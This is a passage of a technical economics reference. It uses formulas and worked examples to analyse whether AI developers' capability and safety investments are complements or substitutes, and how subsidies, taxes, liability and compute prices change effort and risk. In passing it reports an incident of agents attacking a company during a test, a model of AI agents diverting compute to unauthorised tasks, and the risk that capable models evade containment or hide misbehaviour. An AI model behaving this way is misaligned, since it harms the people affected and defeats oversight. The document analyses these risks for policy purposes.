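If returns to capability diminish, V″ is negative, and any positive spillover makes the efforts substitutes. RLHF then supplies some of the capability the developer would otherwise have gotten from a larger training run, so the payoff is not supermodular. An alignment tax makes γ negative, so γV″ is positive. The efforts are then complements, because a developer that has lost capability to safety work values the next unit of capability more.

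Some scenarios in Gan's model of compute allocation include a spillover of this kind. In them, the speed of capability research varies with (x + 0.2s)^½, where x and s are the shares of compute that go to capability and safety research. With x at 50%, raising s from 5% to 15% speeds up capability research by about 2%, for a given model and stock of chips. But one more chip for capability research then adds about 2% less speed, so the two efforts are weak substitutes in producing research speed.

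The spillover still matters to a regulator that sets the shares itself. Gan considers a regulator that must commit to fixed shares before it knows how safety research works. In one main case, its rule could leave the risk of catastrophe as much as 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed rule would. The regulator could eliminate this gap by learning in advance whether the spillover exists, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. This is because a spillover changes how much delay and lost customer service a given rule causes.

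Returns to capability need not diminish. If a small lead wins the market, an extra unit can be worth more than the one before it, and then V″ is positive and the spillover makes the efforts complements. Gan's race model treats the contest for first place as a separate part of the incentive to race, alongside discounting and the danger that each laboratory imposes on others. But a contest does not give every competitor increasing returns. Take a prize that the developer wins with probability

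q = K^m / (K^m + B^m)

where B is the rival's capability level and m measures how much a lead matters. With m = 1 this is the usual contest formula, and a 10% lead gives a 52% chance of winning. With m = 4 the same lead gives 59%. Differentiating twice shows that returns increase only if

q < ½ × (1 − 1/m)

The usual formula, with m = 1, always has diminishing returns. With m = 4, returns are increasing only for a developer whose chance of winning is below 37.5%. However large m is, a developer with at least an even chance of winning has diminishing returns, so in this formula a positive spillover can make the efforts complements only for a developer that is behind.

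An all-or-nothing prize shows why capability spillovers differ from complementarity. Suppose capability effort c and safety effort s are each 0 or 1, the developer's capability is K = c + 0.2s, and it wins a prize of 10 if K exceeds the rival's capability. We can ignore costs because they do not affect the cross-difference.

| Rival's capability | Choices (c, s) that win | Cross-difference |
|---|---|---|
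| 1.1 | (1, 1) only | 10, complements |
| 0.9 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0, independent |
| 0.1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) | −10, substitutes |

The spillover is 0.2 in every row. The developer needs both efforts to win against a strong rival, but either effort is enough against a very weak one, so the other adds nothing.

### Spillovers that grow with the model

A spillover may also be larger on a stronger model. The pattern that Bai and colleagues found, a tax on small models and a bonus on large ones, suggests that F_cs is positive for RLHF. The simplest formula with this property is

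K = c × (1 + γs)

in which safety effort raises capability by a percentage and not by a fixed amount. Return to the developer that values capability at 10√K, and let ten units of safety effort raise capability by 125%. Four units of capability effort then give K = 9, as before. A fifth unit takes K to 11.25 and is worth 3.54. With no safety effort it was worth 2.36, and with the fixed spillover it was worth 1.62. The spillover at four units of capability effort is five units of capability in both cases, but one case makes the efforts complements and the other makes them substitutes.

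Whether the interaction term outweighs the curvature term depends on two ratios. With positive F_c, F_s and V′, the sum of the two terms is positive when

K × F_cs / (F_c × F_s) > −K × V″ / V′

The left side is 0 for a fixed spillover and 1 for a proportional one. The right side measures how fast returns to capability diminish. It is ½ if value is 10√K, 1 if value rises with the logarithm of K, and more than 1 if value levels off towards a ceiling. A proportional spillover therefore makes the efforts complements unless value flattens faster than a logarithm.

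For the usual contest formula, the right side equals 2q. With a proportional spillover, the efforts are therefore complements for a developer with less than an even chance of winning and substitutes for one with more than an even chance. Even an analyst who knew that RLHF had a proportional spillover would need to know whether the developer was ahead to tell whether its efforts were complements.

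Published models differ on the form of the spillover. Gan adds it to capability compute. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a regulator that brokers cooperation between laboratories, charges them a fee and spends the money on alignment research. Part of that money leaks into capability and raises the growth rate of the laboratories' value, so the same leak adds more to a laboratory that is already worth more. If the leak is large enough, each extra deal speeds up capability more than it improves safety. Both forms are assumptions, and choosing one for convenience would also mean choosing the sign of the interaction.

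### Expected accident losses

Two of the three parts of the accident term can be negative. The part with R_KK is negative if each unit of capability adds more risk than the last, because a spillover then raises the risk from further capability. The part with R_K is negative if safety effort makes capability effort more productive, because each unit of capability effort then adds more risk.

This second effect cannot by itself reverse the sign of the interaction term at the developer's chosen point. The two effects sum to (V′ − L × R_K) × F_cs. A developer that makes some capability effort increases it until (V′ − L × R_K) × F_c equals the price p_c. Since F_c and p_c are positive, V′ − L × R_K is also positive at that point, so the sum has the same sign as F_cs.

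The remaining part, −L × R_Ks × F_c, usually makes the efforts complements. Safety effort makes each further unit of capability less dangerous, so R_Ks is negative and this part is positive.

There is an exception at very high levels of risk. Suppose, roughly as in Gan's allocation model, that safety work reduces the cumulative hazard H (the total danger over the whole period) by a given proportion, and that the chance of a disaster is 1 − e^(−H). If that chance starts at 25%, a 10% rise in hazard from extra capability adds 2.1 percentage points, but only 1.2 if safety work first halves the hazard. If the chance starts at 75%, the same rise adds 3.2 points without the safety work and 3.3 with it. R_Ks changes sign when the chance of disaster passes 63%, because at that level much of the added hazard falls on cases that would have ended in disaster anyway. Gan's two scenarios, with starting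 risks of 75% and 25%, lie on opposite sides of that point.

A disaster may also destroy what capability earns, in which case the loss is no longer a fixed L. Let P(s) be the chance that no disaster happens, and suppose the developer earns V(c) only in that case:

U = P(s) × V(c) − p_c × c − p_s × s

The cross-partial is P′ × V′, which is positive whenever safety effort makes survival more likely and capability has value. The efforts are therefore complements even though there is no spillover. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* has a similar structure for less serious failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. It assumes that further safety training does not make a model less useful, and that accidents increase in proportion to use. A business that does this training therefore gains more from each improvement in safety if it sells more. A more capable model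 that cuts its production costs would lead it to sell more, raising the return on safety training.

Adding a pure spillover to the survival formula brings the opposing forces together. If the developer earns P(s) × V(c + γs), then

U_cs = P′ × V′ + γ × P × V″

With V = K^η and η between 0 and 1, this is positive when

s × P′ / P > (1 − η) × γs / K

The left side is the percentage rise in the chance of survival from 1% more safety effort. On the right, γs/K is the share of the system's capability that came from safety work. If that share is 10% and η is ½, the threshold is 0.05, so to meet the condition, 10% more safety effort must raise the chance of survival by about 0.5%, for example from 90% to 90.45%. A developer that already puts its chance of survival at 99.9% cannot meet the condition, because the chance has almost no room to rise. Two developers with the same technology and customers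 can therefore have cross-partials of opposite signs because they disagree about the danger.

### Two directions of spillover

Safety work can build capability, and capability can make safety work easier or harder. Neither of these facts about the technology implies the other. Complementarity between two efforts, by contrast, is symmetric, so it has the same sign in both directions.

*Safety isn't safety without a social model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always make powerful AI arrive sooner. One of its examples is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which helps developers understand what they are building and so build it faster. This is an argument about F_s, the effect of safety work on capability. It gives a reason to worry about the side effects of safety research, but it does not imply that a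 developer who does more of that research will also spend more on capability.

Greater capability affects safety work differently depending on the problem. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capability, predicts that some safety problems will go away as models improve, while others will worsen or appear only at scale. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) also describes the overall effect of greater capability on safety as mixed. Capability and safety investment are substitutes when a problem fades as models improve. If larger models stop misunderstanding instructions, for example, a developer planning a larger model has less reason to pay for training against misunderstandings. When a problem grows with capability, the two investments are complements as long as safety work remains effective against it.

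More capable models can also do some of the safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) predicts that automation will speed up both kinds of research, but warns that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, particularly if models hide their misbehaviour. The pace of capability progress matters as well as the level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if developers replace their models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each one for safety work. Capability effort therefore raises the return on safety effort when it produces a better research tool, but may lower that return when it shortens the time each tool is in use. The trade-off parameter of Jensen and colleagues represents another possibility, that higher performance makes a given level of safety more expensive to reach.

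Benchmark scores cannot easily separate the two directions. *Safetywashing* recommends reporting how closely scores on new safety evaluations correlate with capability across models. A high correlation is a warning that a safety score may only be measuring capability, but it could arise because safety training improves general performance, because stronger models behave better without any safety training, or both. Kapelko uses a correlation of this kind as the share of alignment spending that ends up improving capability. That is a strong assumption, since a correlation across finished models does not measure how additional alignment spending would affect capability.

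### Five kinds of safety work

The table gives the likely sign of each term, assuming diminishing returns to capability. Positive terms push capability and safety investment towards being complements, and negative terms push them towards being substitutes. The signs are judgements based on how each kind of work operates, not measurements.

| Safety work | Effect on capability (F_s) | Curvature term | Interaction term | Accident term |
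|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | positive | − | + if stronger models gain more | + |
| Interpretability that finds training bugs | positive | − | + | unclear |
| Pre-release testing | negative, through delay | + | − | + |
| Containment | zero or negative | 0 or + | 0 or − | + |
| Refusal training | zero or negative | 0 or + | 0 or − | +, often small |

The interaction term probably dominates when a developer does little RLHF, and the curvature term may dominate when it does a lot. Without some RLHF, a larger training run may earn little from chatbot customers. Once the model answers well, further RLHF may add only a little quality, which a larger run could also have supplied. The payoff would then be supermodular only when the developer does little RLHF. The main unknown is how much the gain from further RLHF depends on model size at the amounts developers now spend.

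Interpretability research can find training bugs, and a bug that wastes a tenth of a training run costs more on a larger run. The spillover is therefore roughly proportional to the size of the run, and the interaction term should outweigh diminishing returns unless the value of capability flattens faster than a logarithm. It is unknown how often interpretability finds bugs that ordinary debugging would miss, or how it affects accidents. Interpretability may reveal a danger, but by speeding up training it may also leave less time to act on it.

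According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Let P(s) be the chance of avoiding a costly failure, V(c) the model's value, and D(s) the fraction of that value that remains after the delay, so that the developer earns P(s) × D(s) × V(c). Safety and capability investment are complements if testing raises P by a larger percentage than it lowers D. Suppose a month of tests raises P from 90% to 92%, a gain of about 2.2%. The two investments are then complements if the delay reduces the model's value by 1%, and substitutes if it reduces it by 5%.

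A developer that tests only to protect its earnings stops before the delay costs more than the tests save, so capability and safety investment are complements at the level of testing it chooses. If it also fears a large fixed loss, such as a legal penalty, it may test beyond that point, and then the two can be substitutes. Outsiders do not know how much value a month's delay destroys, which depends on how close the nearest rival is.

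**Containment.** Containment does not change the model's underlying ability, so there is little spillover and the accident term dominates, giving the plus sign in the example with three activities. But if the restrictions block a fixed share of a model's useful actions, they take more from a stronger model, and the interaction term is negative. The largest unknown is whether more capable models can evade containment. If each gain in capability reduced the protection from monitoring, R_Ks could turn positive, and the two efforts would become substitutes at the levels of capability where a disaster is most likely.

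**Refusal training.** Training a model to decline dangerous requests adds little capability and may remove some, because the model can learn to decline harmless requests too. A stronger model could give a criminal more useful help, so the accident term should be positive. It may also be very small for the developer, since L leaves out harm to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are hard to trace to their source. For example, a developer may suffer no loss when its model is used to make intimate images of people without their consent. If L is close to zero, the sign depends mostly on how over-refusal affects customers. When a model turns away a fixed share of legitimate requests, more value is lost the more capable the model is. Refusal training and capability work would then be substitutes, even though refusal training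 has no positive spillover.

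## What safety policies do to effort, capability and risk

Capability effort c and safety effort s may be complements for one kind of safety work and substitutes for another, and for some kinds nobody knows which. A regulator can still work out what a policy would do in either case. The sign of the cross-partial U_cs often determines whether each effort rises or falls, but it rarely determines whether risk does, because that depends on how much each effort changes. The derivations and numbers in this section are original to this reference unless a source is cited.

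### How the two efforts respond

Let U(c, s) be the developer's payoff before any policy, and suppose it is smooth and strictly concave, like a dome with a single peak. The second derivatives U_cc and U_ss are then negative, since each effort has diminishing returns. A subsidy of t per unit of safety effort adds t × s to the payoff, and at the best choice

U_c = 0 and U_s + t = 0

A slightly higher subsidy changes both efforts, and both conditions must still hold afterwards, so

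U_cc × dc + U_cs × ds = 0

U_cs × dc + U_ss × ds = −dt

Solving the two equations gives

ds/dt = −U_cc / D

dc/dt = U_cs / D

where D = U_cc × U_ss − U_cs², the determinant of the second derivatives, is positive for a strictly concave payoff. Safety effort therefore always rises. Capability effort moves with the sign of U_cs, rising if the efforts are complements and falling if they are substitutes. An interaction of either sign makes D smaller, so safety effort rises by more than it would if the developer could not adjust its capability effort.

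A tax of τ per unit of capability effort subtracts τ × c, and the same steps give

dc/dτ = U_ss / D

ds/dτ = −U_cs / D

A tax on capability effort always lowers that effort. It also lowers safety effort if the two efforts are complements, and raises it if they are substitutes. The tax changes safety effort by the same amount that an equal safety subsidy changes capability effort, but in the opposite direction. For example, if a safety subsidy of 1 adds 0.2 units of capability effort, a capability tax of 1 removes 0.2 units of safety effort.

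Economists know these formulas from the theory of a firm that buys two inputs. Bröcker and Requate (2022), in *Substitution and size effect for factor demand revisited*, split the cross effect into two parts. When one input becomes cheaper, the firm uses less of the other to make a given amount of output. It also changes how much it makes. If the inputs are complements, it makes more and needs more of both, and they show that this expansion always outweighs the substitution. Applying this to pollution, they conclude that subsidising a clean input can increase the use of a dirty one, and that taxing the dirty input need not increase the use of the clean one. Here, safety effort corresponds to the clean input and capability effort to the dirty one.

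### Five policies

The table shows the direction in which each effort changes under the five policies from the start of this reference. A question mark means that the sign of U_cs does not determine the direction.

| Policy | Complements: c | Complements: s | Substitutes: c | Substitutes: s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety subsidy | + | + | − | + |
| Binding safety floor | + | + | − | + |
| Capability tax | − | − | − | + |
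| Subsidy to an input used by both | + | + | ? | ? |
| Liability | ? | ? | − | + |

**Safety floor.** A binding floor sets s directly, and the developer then adjusts c until U_c = 0 again. Since a subsidy leaves that condition unchanged, a floor and a subsidy that produce the same safety effort also produce the same capability effort. They differ in who pays for the safety effort. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* warns that a developer may leave the market if it must bear the cost of a strict floor. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that a weak floor may reduce safety when there are several companies in a supply chain.

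**Capability tax.** Few real taxes fall on c alone. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys corporate income taxes, consumption taxes on AI services and excises on specific AI activities, and lists measurement and leakage among the pitfalls. In this model, an income tax that lets the developer deduct every cost and loss scales the whole payoff, so it changes neither effort. A consumption tax lowers the return on anything customers pay for, which includes safety effort if safer systems sell better. An excise on training compute comes closest to a tax on c, but it also falls on safety work that uses training runs, such as RLHF.

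**Shared input.** Suppose each unit of capability effort uses one unit of compute, each unit of safety effort uses β units, and the government pays v per unit of compute. Then

dc/dv = (−U_ss + β × U_cs) / D

ds/dv = (−β × U_cc + U_cs) / D

If capability and safety effort are complements, every term is positive and cheaper compute raises both. If they are substitutes, the terms have opposite signs. When β is small, cheaper compute mostly makes capability effort cheaper, and the extra capability effort displaces safety effort. When β is large, capability effort may fall instead. They cannot both fall, because the developer never buys less compute when compute is cheaper. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that if returns to capability diminish, any gain in a developer's power leads it to spend more on safety. The post adds that the effect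 is weaker in practice because advances spread between companies. In a close race, returns to capability may not diminish, and then the argument would not apply.

Higher liability (L) discourages capability effort and encourages safety effort, provided that safety effort lowers risk on balance. If the two efforts are substitutes, these changes reinforce each other. If they are complements, the developer may cut capability effort because it is riskier and then have less use for safety effort, or it may add so much safety effort that more capability becomes worthwhile.

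The subsidy row assumes that the government pays per unit of the developer's own safety effort. Doing the safety work for the developer is a different policy. If the developer cares only about the total amount of safety work and buys its own share at a constant price, it cuts its own effort by one unit for each unit it receives free, until it does none. The downstream businesses in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* respond this way to their model provider, doing less of their own safety training when it does more. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related concern about charities. It argues that companies' commercial incentives to invest in safety rose sharply after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked that company during a test. Charitable work that removes such warning signs may therefore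 only replace work that companies would have done after seeing them.

### From effort to risk

Write b for the number of units of capability whose danger one more unit of safety effort offsets. In the notation of the risk formula, b = −R_s / R_K. If b is 2, a unit of safety effort cancels the added risk from two units of capability. A subsidy raises safety effort by ds and capability by dc + γ × ds, so it lowers risk when b × ds is larger than dc + γ × ds. Dividing by ds and substituting the response formulas gives

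b > γ + U_cs / |U_cc|

The right side is the change in capability that comes with each extra unit of safety effort. It combines γ, the spillover from the safety work itself, with the capability effort that the developer adds or drops in response.

If the efforts are complements, both rise. Capability effort raises risk and safety effort lowers it, so the net effect on risk depends on b. If they are substitutes and there is no spillover, safety effort rises and capability falls. The right side is then negative, so the subsidy lowers risk however little each unit of safety effort protects.

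With a positive spillover, substitutes no longer give a guarantee, but they come surprisingly close in the pure-spillover case, leaving accident losses aside. If capability effort has a constant price p_c, the developer expands c until V′(K) = p_c, so the price alone fixes K. Suppose a subsidy adds 10 units of safety effort with a spillover of 0.2. K would rise by 2 if c stayed the same, so the developer cuts c by 2. Capability doesn't change, and risk falls. This stops working when the developer has no capability effort left to cut. It also weakens when the marginal cost of capability effort rises with the amount of effort, for example because good researchers are scarce. Cutting effort then lowers its marginal cost, so the developer cuts less, and capability still rises by part of the spillover.

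### A worked example

The following invented payoff contains both effects:

U = 10K − K²/2 + 4s − s²/2 − c²/2 + mcs + ts, with K = c + γs

Capability has diminishing returns, safety effort has some commercial value of its own, and the cost of capability effort rises with scale. The term mcs makes each effort more valuable when there is more of the other, perhaps because customers want a product that is both capable and safe. The second derivatives are

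U_cc = −2, U_ss = −(1 + γ²), U_cs = m − γ

Because these are constants, the responses are the same at any starting point, and the coefficients 10 and 4 affect only the levels. The next table shows the effect of raising the subsidy t from 0 to 1, with risk measured by the index K − bs.

| Developer | Change in s | Change in c | Change in K | Subsidy lowers risk if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover, no interaction (γ = 0, m = 0) | +1 | 0 | 0 | b > 0 |
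| Spillover only (γ = 0.5, m = 0) | +0.889 | −0.222 | +0.222 | b > 0.25 |
| Spillover and interaction (γ = 0.5, m = 1) | +0.889 | +0.222 | +0.667 | b > 0.75 |

With the spillover alone the efforts are substitutes, since U_cs = −0.5. The developer cuts capability effort by 0.222, but the extra safety effort adds 0.444 units of capability, so K still rises. Adding the interaction makes the efforts complements, with U_cs = +0.5. Safety effort responds by exactly the same amount as before, because D depends on the square of U_cs. A regulator who watched only safety effort could not tell these two developers apart, yet one subsidy adds three times as much capability as the other. (With the interaction, K starts at 12.67, beyond the point where 10K − K²/2 peaks. The developer goes that far because capability effort also makes its safety effort more valuable.)

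If the developer with both effects instead faces a tax of 1 per unit of capability effort, its capability effort falls by 0.556, its safety effort by 0.222 and K by 0.667. Risk falls only if b is below 3. If b is above 3, risk rises because the lost safety effort adds more risk than the lost capability removes.

In this example the subsidy lowers risk when b exceeds 0.75 and the tax lowers it when b is less than 3, so at least one of them works whatever the value of b. The same is true for any strictly concave payoff with complementary efforts, because strict concavity puts the tax threshold, γ + |U_ss| / U_cs, above the subsidy threshold. A regulator needs a rough idea of b to choose the right policy, and nobody has a good estimate of b for a frontier developer.

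Combining the subsidy with the tax avoids the problem. For the developer with both effects, a subsidy of 1 and a tax of 1 leave K unchanged, cut capability effort by 0.333 and raise safety effort by 0.667. Risk falls for any positive b. The ratio of tax to subsidy needed to keep K unchanged differs between developers, and a tax of 0.5 is enough for the one with only the spillover. A regulator that could measure K would not need to know this ratio in advance, because it could raise the tax until K returned to its earlier level. It would still have to distinguish capability effort from safety effort to collect the tax.

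Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds something similar in a model of a whole economy. Firms run AI agents that may divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, which raises the chance of a loss that hits everyone. Firms can pay for verification to discourage this. If all firms verify more but keep the same AI capacity, wages rise, useful work by the agents becomes less profitable, diversion falls by less than intended, and welfare may not improve. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can improve welfare. In a numerical example with two sectors, a small tax on AI capacity raises welfare when applied to one sector but lowers it when applied to the other, because each tax also changes investment in the untaxed sector.

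### Liability

Liability looks like the least predictable policy in the table, because under complements neither effort has a definite direction. Its effect on risk, however, has a definite sign. Let the developer's choice at a loss of L₁ produce risk R₁, and its choice at a higher loss L₂ produce risk R₂. Each choice is best at its own level of L. Adding the two inequalities, as for the subsidy to a single effort, cancels the commercial value and the costs of both choices and leaves

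(L₂ − L₁) × (R₁ − R₂) ≥ 0

So risk cannot rise when L rises. The argument holds for changes of any size and does not require complements, substitutes, smoothness or concavity. It works because liability puts a price on risk itself, whereas the other four policies price or limit the things that produce risk.

Liability and the safety subsidy are also linked. For smooth payoffs,

ds/dL = −dR/dt

Liability therefore raises a developer's safety effort exactly when a safety subsidy lowers risk. For the developer with the spillover and the interaction, both happen when b is above 0.75. If b is 0.5, raising L by one unit cuts capability effort by 0.556 and safety effort by 0.222, and the risk index falls by 0.556. An observer who saw the safety team shrink could infer that a small safety subsidy to this developer would raise risk, but not that the law had failed.

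*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes a case in which liability reduces safety investment. Making a model provider liable for accidents raises the return on preventing them, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces how much is worth investing in safety. The second effect is larger when most of the new cost comes from accidents that further safety training cannot prevent. If the law only moves existing liability from the businesses that use the model to the provider, safety investment doesn't change, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. The paper's analysis covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes.

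The guarantee holds only if the developer judges risk correctly and L rises with the danger the regulator cares about. A disaster might cost far more than the company is worth, and raising its legal liability cannot make a bankrupt company pay more. The result also covers only one developer's response, and a rival may take the business that developer gives up.

### If risk depends on the ratio of capability to safety

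The index K − bs treats each unit of safety effort as equally protective. A more capable system may need proportionally more safety work, so that risk depends on K/s. The spillover then drops out, because

K/s = (c + γs)/s = c/s + γ

A subsidy lowers the ratio of capability effort to safety effort whenever safety effort rises by a larger percentage. This always happens when the two are substitutes, however large the spillover, but not necessarily when they are complements. In the worked example, the ratio falls from 1.25 to 1 with neither effect, from 1.12 to 1 with the spillover only, and from 1.24 to 1.2 with both. If risk depends on the ratio, a spillover is less worrying, but the developer's reaction matters more.

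*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how strong that reaction can be. Risk compensation means offsetting a safety improvement by behaving more dangerously. The essay cites a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, who argued that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety this way. It also applies the idea to RLHF, which may make developers comfortable releasing more capable models because the models are more reliable. This would happen even if RLHF had no spillover. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses risk compensation to partly explain GovAI's puzzle about safety breakthroughs that leave systems no safer.

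In the essay's model, outsiders supply the safety work s and a laboratory chooses only the capability level K. Each unit of capability reduces the chance of survival by a fixed proportion, and doubling s halves that proportion, so the chance of survival is e^(−K/s). In the notation used here, the laboratory earns K if there is no disaster and loses L if there is one. Its payoff is

e^(−K/s) × K − (1 − e^(−K/s)) × L

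Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives K = s − L, as long as s exceeds L. The chance of survival is then e^(L/s − 1). If L is zero, the laboratory matches every percentage increase in safety with an equal percentage increase in capability, and survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If L is 1, doubling s from 2 to 4 lowers survival from 61% to 47%. With s at 1 or below, the laboratory does not build the system, and the chance of survival is 100%. Greater liability raises survival, in line with the general result. At s = 4, raising L from 1 to 2 brings survival back up to 61%.

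These figures depend on the assumption that capability can always deliver more value. If its value has a ceiling, the laboratory has no reason to go further once it reaches that ceiling, and additional safety work then lowers risk. With L at 1 and a ceiling of 9 on K, survival falls to 41% at s = 10 and rises again to 64% at s = 20. The essay uses aircraft to illustrate this U shape. If aeroplanes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, few people would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further work greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight.

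A commenter objected that compensation requires restraint, since making systems safer cannot speed up a developer that is already going as fast as it can. The author agreed that developers were showing little restraint at the time, but expected more once systems offered very large gains along with large risks. Empirical evidence from other fields is mixed. Compensation seems to be strong in NASCAR racing, where going slightly faster can win the race, but many studies of ordinary driving found little or none. The essay notes that such studies may miss a response that takes years.

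### If the developer ignores most of the harm

The response formulas contain only the developer's own payoff, so they hold whether or not the developer cares about harm to others, but that concern affects the sign of U_cs. A small L shrinks the accident term, so if returns to capability diminish and safety work has a simple spillover, the two efforts are likely to be substitutes, and a subsidy then lowers the developer's capability effort. The commenter makes the same point in another form. However, a disaster that would also destroy the developer's earnings gives it a reason for restraint even when L is zero, as in the essay's model.

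Indifference to harm also makes the direction of risk more important. Let H be the total harm from a disaster, of which the developer bears L. At its own best choice, a small change in its efforts has no first-order effect on its payoff. If customers neither gain nor lose, the change in total welfare from a small subsidy is therefore

dW/dt = −(H − L) × dR/dt

If the developer bears all the harm, H equals L, and a small subsidy has no first-order effect on welfare even if it changes risk. The more harm the developer ignores, the more a small reduction in risk raises welfare and a small increase lowers it.

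A developer may also misjudge the danger instead of ignoring it. If the laboratory in the essay's model believes its systems are as safe as they would be with twice the safety work, and L is zero, it chooses twice as much capability. The chance of survival falls from 37% to 14%, and additional safety work still has no effect on it. This kind of error changes the level of risk but not the direction in which a policy moves it. The direction can change if the developer is wrong about the benefit of additional safety work.

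### Large policies

The formulas describe small changes. For larger ones, safety effort still never falls when a subsidy for it rises, by the same argument that applied to a single effort. Predicting the direction of capability effort requires a stronger condition. *Profit Maximization* (Border, 2020) proves that if a cross-partial is non-negative everywhere, the best choice moves in the same direction as the parameter, however large the change. Here c is the choice and a binding floor on s is the parameter, so if U_cs ≥ 0 everywhere, no floor lowers the capability effort of a developer that stays in business. If U_cs is positive at low levels of safety effort and negative at high ones, as it may be for RLHF, a modest floor could raise capability effort and a strict one could lower it.

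The effect on risk can reverse even if U_cs never changes sign. Safety work probably has diminishing returns, so b falls as s rises. In the earlier example with the spillover and the interaction, setting b to 10/s makes risk K − 10 ln s. The developer starts with 10.2 units of safety effort, where b is 0.98 and the subsidy lowers risk. Risk is lowest at a subsidy of 3.5, where s is 13.3 and b is 0.75, and it rises if the subsidy increases further. Above a subsidy of about 7.6, risk is higher than with no subsidy, although safety effort is by then two-thirds higher. A pilot scheme with a small subsidy would show risk falling, so it would be a poor guide to the effect of a large one.

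In races, by contrast, Jensen and colleagues find that a modest compute subsidy to one competitor can reduce safety, while a very large one makes that competitor safer because its rivals can no longer compete.

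## Compute prices and fixed budgets

Capability and safety work both use chips, so a government can influence both through the price of compute. If the two are complements, cheaper compute increases both, but the finished system may still be more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues built their race model to find out when a change in the price of compute makes a disaster less likely.

### A race with a price for compute

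Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it into X_p, used for performance, and X_s, used for safety. These are its capability effort and its safety effort. Two formulas turn compute into results:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance. In this model only, s is the level of safety reached, not the effort spent on it. It is expressed as odds, so the developer's chance of causing no disaster is σ = s/(1 + s), which is 90% when s = 9. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly results grow with compute, so with β = 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. Experiments on neural networks support a formula of this shape for performance. There is much less evidence for the safety formula, and Jensen and colleagues rely on a few safety benchmarks.

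The parameter θ links the two formulas. A 1% rise in performance lowers the safety odds by about θ%. If θ is positive, more capable systems are harder to make safe, and if it is zero, performance does not affect safety. If θ is negative, better performance improves safety even without extra spending on safety. The paper's example of a negative θ, the self-driving car, fits the formula poorly because it concerns what customers want, and in the model safety does not help a developer win customers. A more capable AI system that helps researchers find flaws would be a better example.

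θ should not be confused with the spillover γ. The formula for p contains no safety effort, so γ is zero in this model, and the product benefit of RLHF is missing.

As before, a developer wins a prize of 1 with the probability q that the contest formula gives, and a disaster costs it d. Its payoff is

u = σ_all × q − (1 − σ_all) × d − r × (X_s + X_p)

where σ_all is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, found by multiplying together every developer's σ. In a second version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster.

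### When dearer compute makes a disaster less likely

Jensen and colleagues find that, in both versions of their model, a higher compute price for identical developers raises the chance of a safe outcome if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Returns to scale explain this result. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by a factor g, its safety odds change by a factor of g^(α − θβ). Suppose α = β = 0.5, so that safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute. The boundary value of θ, α/β, is then 1. Doubling all compute raises the safety odds by 41% if θ = 0, leaves them unchanged if θ = 1 and lowers them by 29% if θ = 2. A higher compute price reduces both kinds of compute, so it raises the safety odds when θ is above α/β.

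Jensen and colleagues checked this result by solving the model on a computer at a finite number of parameter values, chosen to cover the likely cases. The result held at each one, but they did not prove it. They describe such claims as robust observations about the model's behavior, not as strict mathematical results.

The boundary case can be worked out by hand for the first version of the model. The derivation is this reference's own. With n identical developers, each wins with probability q = 1/n, and the conditions for the best choice of X_p and X_s combine into

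X_p / X_s = (β/α) × (k × (1 + s) − θ), where k = q(1 − q)/(q + d)

The price r has dropped out of both formulas. If θ equals α/β, the safety odds depend only on the ratio X_s/X_p and not on the amount of compute, so the formulas determine both the ratio and the odds. Safety is then the same at every price, as the numerical result implies.

The next table gives the chance, according to the model, that neither of two identical developers causes a disaster when α = β = 0.5, A = 10, B = 1 and d = 1.

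| θ | Compute price 0.1 | Compute price 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.2% | 74.2% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1.5 | 86.5% | 87.3% |

With θ at 1.5, doubling the price of compute cuts the compute used for performance by 44% and the compute used for safety by 53%. A disaster still becomes less likely, because the weaker systems are easier to make safe.

No one knows which side of the boundary real developers are on. Jensen and colleagues mention a possible case where cheaper inputs raise safety, which is Bai and colleagues' finding that helpfulness and harmlessness improve similarly as models get larger. That finding is about model size rather than compute, and it does not measure θ.

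Their result that a very large discount for one developer improves safety, bringing the chance of a safe outcome close to 100%, depends on a prize of fixed size. If each gain in performance has its own value even without rivals, the favoured developer has a reason to keep pushing, and the result is no longer strictly true. There is no simple rule for who should receive a modest discount. When θ is fairly high, helping the developer already better at producing performance is usually safer than helping the laggard, because it widens the gap and relieves the leader of competitive pressure. At still higher values of θ, giving no discount is safest in their example. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's own summary of the paper, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts that depend on behaviour, such as cheaper compute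 for developers that pass a safety audit, are preferable.

### Testing the own-choice condition

Jensen and colleagues do not ask whether capability effort and safety effort are complements in this model. The following test is original to this reference and uses the first version of the model, in which any developer can cause a disaster.

A small percentage rise in X_s raises the developer's σ in proportion to σ(1 − σ). What it gains is proportional to

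σ(1 − σ) × (q + d)

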